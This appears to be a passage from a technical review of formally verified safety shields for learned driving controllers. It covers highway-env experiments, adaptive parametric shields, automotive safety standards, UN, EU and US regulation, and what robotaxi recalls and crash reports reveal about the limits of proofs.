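Prebet and colleagues applied all three methods to the 2025 highway task. The network drives in the simulator highway-env. It scores three actions (brake, hold the speed, accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring one. The safety conditions are those for driving behind another car. The team first rewrote these conditions in terms of the three scores.

The first network had two layers of 256 units. Each entry in the table comes from 1,000 runs that started inside the invariant, so braking in time was always possible. In the second row, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the ego vehicle can brake only at the guaranteed minimum.

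| Car ahead | Network alone | With override | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | reward 17.63, no crash | reward 16.72, no crash | reward 17.63, no crash |
| Brakes hard | reward 5.44, 996 crashes | reward 16.47, no crash | reward 16.47, no crash |

In normal traffic, the override reduces the reward by about 5% and the shield doesn't reduce it, according to slides that Prebet and colleagues showed in June 2025. The slides repeat the first network's other results unchanged. Behind a braking car, the override and the shield earn the same reward but drive differently. The shield held the speed in 6.3% of all steps, while the override never did.

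The network had no faults in the first row, but NCubeV then searched all situations with two cars for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of unsafe input. The team started simulations from inputs in these regions and got 538 crashes with normal traffic and 3,593 with a car ahead that braked hard. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes with normal traffic.

So they trained a second network, with changes aimed at these failures:

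- 80% of the practice runs began inside the invariant.
- In each control round, every other car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop.
- The ego vehicle's guaranteed braking equalled its hardest braking, 5 m/s², which simplified the task.
- The network shrank to two layers of 16 units, because the time for verification can grow exponentially with the size.

In 1,000 test runs behind a braking car it never crashed. But verification, this time for two to five cars, failed again.

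| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of unsafe input | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from them, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from them, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

These counts do not show which network is safer. The second check covered more cars, and the number of regions depends on how many linear pieces a network has, not on how much of the road the regions cover. The counts also do not contradict the clean test, because if one start in a thousand led to a crash, 1,000 random runs would still all end without a crash with a probability of 37%. Random tests measure how often a network fails and can miss rare failures that the verifier searches for.

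Even a successful check would not have covered a queue of braking cars, because the team assumed that each car beyond the one directly ahead was faster than the car behind it.

### When the simulator and the model disagree

Prebet and colleagues traced most of the failures to the training. The cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was designed to study congestion. They seldom brake hard, so training among them gives a network little incentive to keep its distance. The simulator also lets the ego vehicle brake at full power every time, although the written specification guarantees only the weaker value b. The training runs also seem to begin in a narrow range of situations, since the verifier found many other starting points that led to crashes in normal traffic.

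A second problem was that the simulator's actions did not match the specification. "Brake" slows the car in the specification, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up when the network brakes, because the new target is 15 m/s. The command to go faster can likewise slow the car. Theorems about the specification don't apply to such a car, so the team changed the setting and trained their own networks instead of checking the supplied ones.

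The simulator, rather than the network, caused some of the crashes. From 181 of the starting points in normal traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the second network's car hit the car in front even when it braked immediately, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator calculates motion in small steps and treats the speed as constant within each one. If it uses the speed at the start of the step, a braking car travels too far, by the distance it would cover in half a step at its initial speed. At ten steps per second, that is 1.5 metres for a car braking from 30 m/s and 1 metre for a car ahead braking from 20 m/s. The gap is then half a metre too small, which is enough for a collision if the cars would only just have missed each other. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

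The disagreement also weakens the shield's zeros in the table. Justified speculative control is supposed to check the motion against the model and let the learner act freely when they differ. In highway-env they differed so often that the shield would have been off most of the time. The team therefore checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant, and widened the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The 1,000 runs without a crash are strong test evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety there, because it assumes motion that fits the model and the simulator's motion often did not.

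When the model and the simulator disagreed, Prebet and colleagues always treated the model as correct. They admit that this is not always right but say it was defensible here because a written specification supported their choice. Without a specification, a mismatch shows only that the model, the simulator, or both are wrong.

### Shields that loosen as they learn

A shield whose proof assumes the worst road is too cautious on better roads. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a compromise between learning without a model and trusting a single ideal one. Its shield starts with a finite list of plausible models and removes those that observations contradict.

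*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* goes further and leaves whole quantities unknown, such as the effect of the ground on braking in the proof described earlier. Measurements tighten the bounds on these unknowns during the drive. One example is a train whose actual acceleration is θ·u + φ when the controller commands u. Neither θ nor φ is known. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ at most φ₁, the train can count on braking at

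```
θ₁·b − φ₁
```

Suppose b is 1 m/s² and the train is travelling at 30 m/s. With θ₁ = 0.5 and φ₁ = 0.1, the train must allow 1,125 metres to stop. Once measurements have raised θ₁ to 0.9 and lowered φ₁ to 0.02, it must allow only 511 metres. The proof has to show that new information can only widen the envelope, and so never makes a safe state unsafe.

The measurements are noisy, so the bounds need a margin for error. Suppose each reading of the acceleration has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the designers accept a chance of one in a hundred million that a bound is wrong. A single reading then needs a margin of 0.56 m/s², while the average of 25 independent readings needs only 0.11 m/s². If the unknown changes along the track, as a slope does, old readings become less relevant with every metre, so the shield has to balance using many readings against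 using only recent ones.

Each new bound uses up a little of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. When the budget is gone, the shield stops using noisy readings and the vehicle continues with the bounds it already has. To avoid bias, the program that decides which readings to combine may not see their values, because it could otherwise pick the favorable ones, and it may not reuse a reading in a later cycle.

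The guarantee combines a dL proof with statistics. The proof covers every behaviour that the model allows if all the bounds are correct, and the statistics limit the chance that any bound is ever wrong. The theorem guarantees that a vehicle starting from a permitted state stays safe for ever with probability at least one minus the budget. This holds during learning too, provided that the physical model and the description of the noise are right.

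The team tested the method on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. On each, they trained a learner without a shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one whose shield kept its initial, cautious bounds. All three received the same estimates as input. The table gives the average reward after training and the number of times the unshielded learner crashed during it.

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Cautious shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
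|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on changing tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on changing tracks, regular slopes and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot that must find a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft that meets an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the cautious one, and the remaining loss was largest for the train on the hilly track. Without a shield, the trained aircraft still had 25 collisions in 10,000 test steps.

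The learners also learned to gather information. The robot may cross a river only where it knows there is a bridge, and it can see a bridge only when it is nearby with its lamp on. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank. With the cautious shield, it never learned to cross. The aircraft learned to find out whether the intruder was also trying to avoid a collision, and then needed less drastic manoeuvres. The trains learned to combine few readings on irregular tracks and many on regular ones, and performed about as well as the best fixed rule or better.

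The shield increased training time moderately, by between 2.5% and 14.3%, in a version that nobody had optimised for speed. The framework turned the four designs into 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. None of the 32 statements involves probability, because the framework handles the statistics separately.

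The simulated vehicles obeyed the models and noise formulas in the proofs, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software behaves as the theorem predicts. On a real vehicle, the assumptions about noise would be the weak point. A failure chance of one in a hundred million depends on errors of more than five standard deviations, which engineers see too rarely to check whether they follow the normal distribution. Designers can use Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the standard deviation, but a single reading would then need a margin of about 1,000 m/s². These margins also assume that the errors are independent and average out to zero. If a sensor always reads 0.2 m/s² too low, averaging 25 readings shrinks the margin to 0.11 m/s² but leaves the error at 0.2 m/s², so the shield loosens its limits based on a bound that is probably false.

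## What approval for the road needs beyond a proof

A proved envelope covers one part of a car's behaviour, but a company that puts the car on public roads is responsible for all of it. The company needs good reasons to believe that the sensors detect what they should, the brakes and computers keep working, and the car can handle floods, roadworks and police officers. Four industry standards guide this reasoning, and dL proofs can support some of it.

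### Four standards

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a speed sensor that fails or a computer that hangs. Engineers list the hazards each fault could cause and rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well a driver could still cope. The ratings run from A to D, and D has the strictest demands, including a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard recommends formal verification at levels C and D but does not require it.

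ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in fog. The EU approval rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) make a similar distinction, using "functional safety" for faults and "operational safety" for missed detections, bad weather and other people's foreseeable mistakes.

UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that divides the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. The standard does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance.

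IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users for which a safety model must state a limit, such as the hardest braking of the car ahead, but leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. In dL models, B, A and the speed limit V are limits of this kind. Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 among the efforts to bring responsibility-sensitive safety into standards.

### Where a proof fits

Selvaraj and colleagues show how a proof enters this process, using the example of a car that drives itself within its lane. A safety goal in the style of ISO 26262 might be that the car always keeps a safe distance from objects in front, so that it never collides with them. From this they derive the requirement that the decision software always request a safe acceleration. Neither the goal nor the requirement can be proved as written, because an object may appear too close for any car to stop. The dL theorem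 replaces them with a conditional statement, and each condition needs its own evidence.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The controller's commands keep the car safe if the assumptions hold | dL proof |
| The software on board issues only such commands | refinement proof or runtime monitor |
| The brakes deliver at least b, and the computer decides at least every T seconds | brake tests, fault analysis under ISO 26262 |
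| The sensors find every obstacle that matters | tests and analysis under ISO 21448 |
| Other drivers stay within the assumed limits | traffic data, with IEEE 2846 as a checklist |
| The car notices when it leaves its operational design domain | road and simulator tests |
| The car obeys police officers, school buses and road closures | road and simulator tests |

The proof fully supports only the first row, and it continues to do so when the company changes the main driving software.

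However, the proof does not make the other rows any more likely to be true. If a radar misses a stationary lorry once in a million encounters, even a controller proved safe gets no signal to brake in that encounter.

### What the UN and EU rules require

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) summarises them. An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, submit a safety case and report problems after launch. They must also combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single validation method is enough.

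The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

The forum adopted two texts under separate international agreements. The United States belongs to the agreement behind Global Technical Regulation 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member country decides how much of such a text to put into its own law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

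Gardner's summary and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) both list simulation, track tests and road trials as evidence, and neither mentions mathematical proof. A safety case can include a proof, since it can contain any relevant evidence. But a manufacturer that submitted only a proof would fail, because the rules require several methods.

The 2022 EU regulation, which the Commission has since amended, works similarly. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and describes its methods and tools on a form, where it could list a dL proof. The form also has a field for the uncertainty of the results, which is hard to fill in for a proof because the theorem is certain and the uncertainty is in how well the model fits the car.

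### What US federal rules require

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reported in August 2026 that the country still had no federal framework for automated driving, which leaves much of the regulation to the states. A transport bill in the House of Representatives would require manufacturers of automated lorries to produce a safety case.

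The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the vehicle standards, last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017 and is now replacing it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new guidance may include chapters on the safety case and methods of verification. It will be voluntary, and the public can comment until July 2027. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary programme with independent assessors, but withdrew it in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join.

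Federal rules neither require nor forbid formal proofs, but one federal standard provides evidence for an assumption in the proofs. Standard 135, on brakes, requires a passenger car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres in its basic test, an average deceleration of 5.5 m/s². A developer can cite this to support a value for the braking rate b on a dry test track, but not on a wet or icy road.

The test does not measure T. NHTSA proposed in June to measure the stopping distance of a car without a brake pedal from the moment the driving system sends its electronic braking command. This would exclude the time the system needs to notice the obstacle and decide to brake.

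### What robotaxi recalls concern

Companies report safety defects to NHTSA. Seven robotaxi recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 are examples of what goes wrong, though not a full count for the period. Alphabet's Waymo issued five and Amazon's Zoox issued two.

Three recalls concern the choice of response:

- Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again before the bus had switched off its warning lights or pulled in its stop arm (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)).
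- On faster roads, Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).
- Zoox cars crossed lane lines near intersections when they had no need to (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025)).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers a perception problem in 105 Zoox cars, whose software might not detect heavy smoke at the scene of an emergency. Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones at speed, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software's failure to recognise the zone, a response that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

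The remaining two came in November 2026, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Poor recognition or a poor decision could explain either failure. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

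None of the seven defects is too short a following distance, and none is described as a wrong prediction, although Zoox had recalled cars for a wrong prediction in May 2025. Recalls are an imperfect sample because they cover defects that a company can name and fix, and a rare failure to keep a safe distance might never lead to a recall.

A proved safety controller like Zenseact's would probably not have prevented the response failures. It stops the car before a critical point, but another component must supply that point. In the flood case, the software detected the water but did not treat it as a place where the car must stop. In the school bus case, the cars stopped but then decided too early that they could go. The dL model always allows the critical point to move further away, so its theorem remains true even when the software removes the point while children are still crossing.

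The school bus defect also proved hard to fix. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses after a software update and a recall of 3,067 cars, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall.

### What crash reports add

US companies must also report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes in all companies' reports on automated vehicles with the types human drivers have. It cites an analysis of California reports from 2014 to 2017, when companies were still testing. In most of those crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the automated car, usually when the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped.

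Theorems about following another car do not cover these collisions, because the automated car is in front. Prebet and colleagues' theorem for driving ahead covers a car approaching from behind, but its fallback is to accelerate, which does not help a car waiting at a red light.

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that leaving the road was the most common type of crash in Tesla's driver-assistance reports. Lane-keeping proofs, such as those for waypoint following, would be more relevant to these crashes than distance proofs, provided that the car locates the road correctly.

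These sources do not give a percentage for each cause. Crash reports record what hit what, and only the written narrative may explain why. By Electrek's count, Tesla redacts key fields, including the narrative, in 99.9% of its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software failed to detect something, predicted wrongly or chose a bad action.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

Most dL proofs treat a car at rest as safe. In each of two fatal US crashes in October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged when another vehicle hit it. The connection with driver assistance became public only in August 2026, when Electrek matched police accounts to Tesla's filings.

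The first crash was on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, an articulated lorry tried to avoid the stationary car, clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. The second crash was in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, when a pickup truck struck the whole rear of the car and its driver died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

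In the Florida filing, Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as zero. It blacked out its account of the crash, the software version and the field that shows whether the system was meant to work on that road. It did the same in the Arizona filing, so the public does not know why either car stopped. Tesla's systems have a history of braking for obstacles that are not there. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the systems may instead have stopped the cars because the drivers had fallen ill or asleep. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths and more redacted records.

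Both collisions are compatible with a standard dL safety theorem. A car that has stopped before the point m stays before it, so x ≤ m remains true. Both Teslas also met the passive safety standard that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots, because neither car was moving when the other vehicle hit it.

Passive friendly safety also requires the vehicle to leave others enough room to stop. Suppose a car and a lorry are both travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s), and the lorry's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry stops in 128 metres. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 53 metres, so the lorry must have been at least 75 metres behind to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of about 23 metres is enough. Drivers who arrive later need to recognise the stationary car from 128 metres away, which is difficult at night when they expect moving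 traffic.

Regulators have begun to address how an automated car should stop when it cannot continue. The EU regulation defines the "minimal risk condition", the state the car must then reach, as stable and stopped. The car must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless a severe failure has occurred. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, requires cars to be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs). In the UN talks in September, Britain listed open questions about how to define the stopped state, assess its risk and decide what the system must do afterwards.

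A proof that the car reaches the hard shoulder comes closer to these requirements than a proof that it can always brake. Hasuo and colleagues prove this in their extension of RSS, but the car is guaranteed to arrive only if the other cars hold their speeds. Braking in its lane may be the right fallback for an imminent collision but the wrong one for a sensor fault on a motorway, so a safety case has to treat the two situations separately.

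### Use in industry

None of the dL studies described so far proves the controller of a vehicle that is on sale or in commercial service. Among the closest cases, the article by Selvaraj and colleagues describes no product that uses their proved designs, and Ishii did not prove Autoware's own code. The work on ACAS X found errors for the developers to fix, so it influenced a real product but did not certify it. Kabra and colleagues tested their train controllers in simulations.

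Companies disclose little of their safety evidence, so a manufacturer may have a proof that it hasn't published. For example, Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 and kept the safety review secret at Tesla's request.

Suppliers could bring proved safety controllers into products by selling them as components. Britain has raised the idea of approving automated driving systems separately from the car, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the assessment for every model. Its paper says that splitting the requirements between supplier and carmaker would probably be difficult. A dL theorem could help with this, because it states what the component guarantees and what it needs from the rest of the car.

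### How much would a proved layer help?

Supporters argue that a small proved controller underneath a complicated driving program will keep the car from running into the vehicle ahead, however badly the main program behaves, as long as the sensors and brakes work. This becomes more valuable as companies move to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from sensor input to driving decisions. Japan has warned in the UN talks that such systems are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. A proved controller can check the model's commands against proved limits even if nobody understands how the model works.

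The European Commission gave the same UN group evidence that the distance to the vehicle ahead matters. The evidence came from a test of simple warning measures on US recordings of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by that distance, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But human drivers get distracted and follow too closely, and the result does not show that automated cars make the same mistakes.

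Hasuo also makes a legal argument for precise rules. Manufacturers now face liability of uncertain size, and precise rules would define where their responsibility ends. That might encourage companies to deploy automated cars even if the rules prevented few accidents.

Sceptics can point out that the failures behind the recalls involved floods, smoke, school buses and roadworks, and that some cars already do well without a published dL proof. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. If a company's cars already keep their distance well, a proof that they do so adds confidence but may prevent few crashes.

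Their other concern is excessive caution. Hasuo concedes that the prescribed responses can be harsh, making the ride less comfortable and using more fuel. In the earlier example, a car that can guarantee only 4 m/s² must stay 2.6 seconds behind the car ahead. Other drivers will move into such a gap, and each time the car has to drop back again. Needless braking is also a safety risk, because a human driver behind may not expect it.

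How serious that drawback is depends on how often the layer intervenes. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. If a layer had needlessly triggered emergency braking once every 10,000 miles, it would have done so about 17,000 times. Whether that rate would be acceptable depends on how many serious crashes the layer prevented.

A company could measure both numbers before giving the layer any control. It would run the monitor silently in its existing fleet, as Ishii did with recordings, and count how many alarms were followed by a collision or near miss and how many were not. This would show how much the proved layer adds to that fleet. The result could differ between a robotaxi with many sensors and a cheaper car that relies on cameras.
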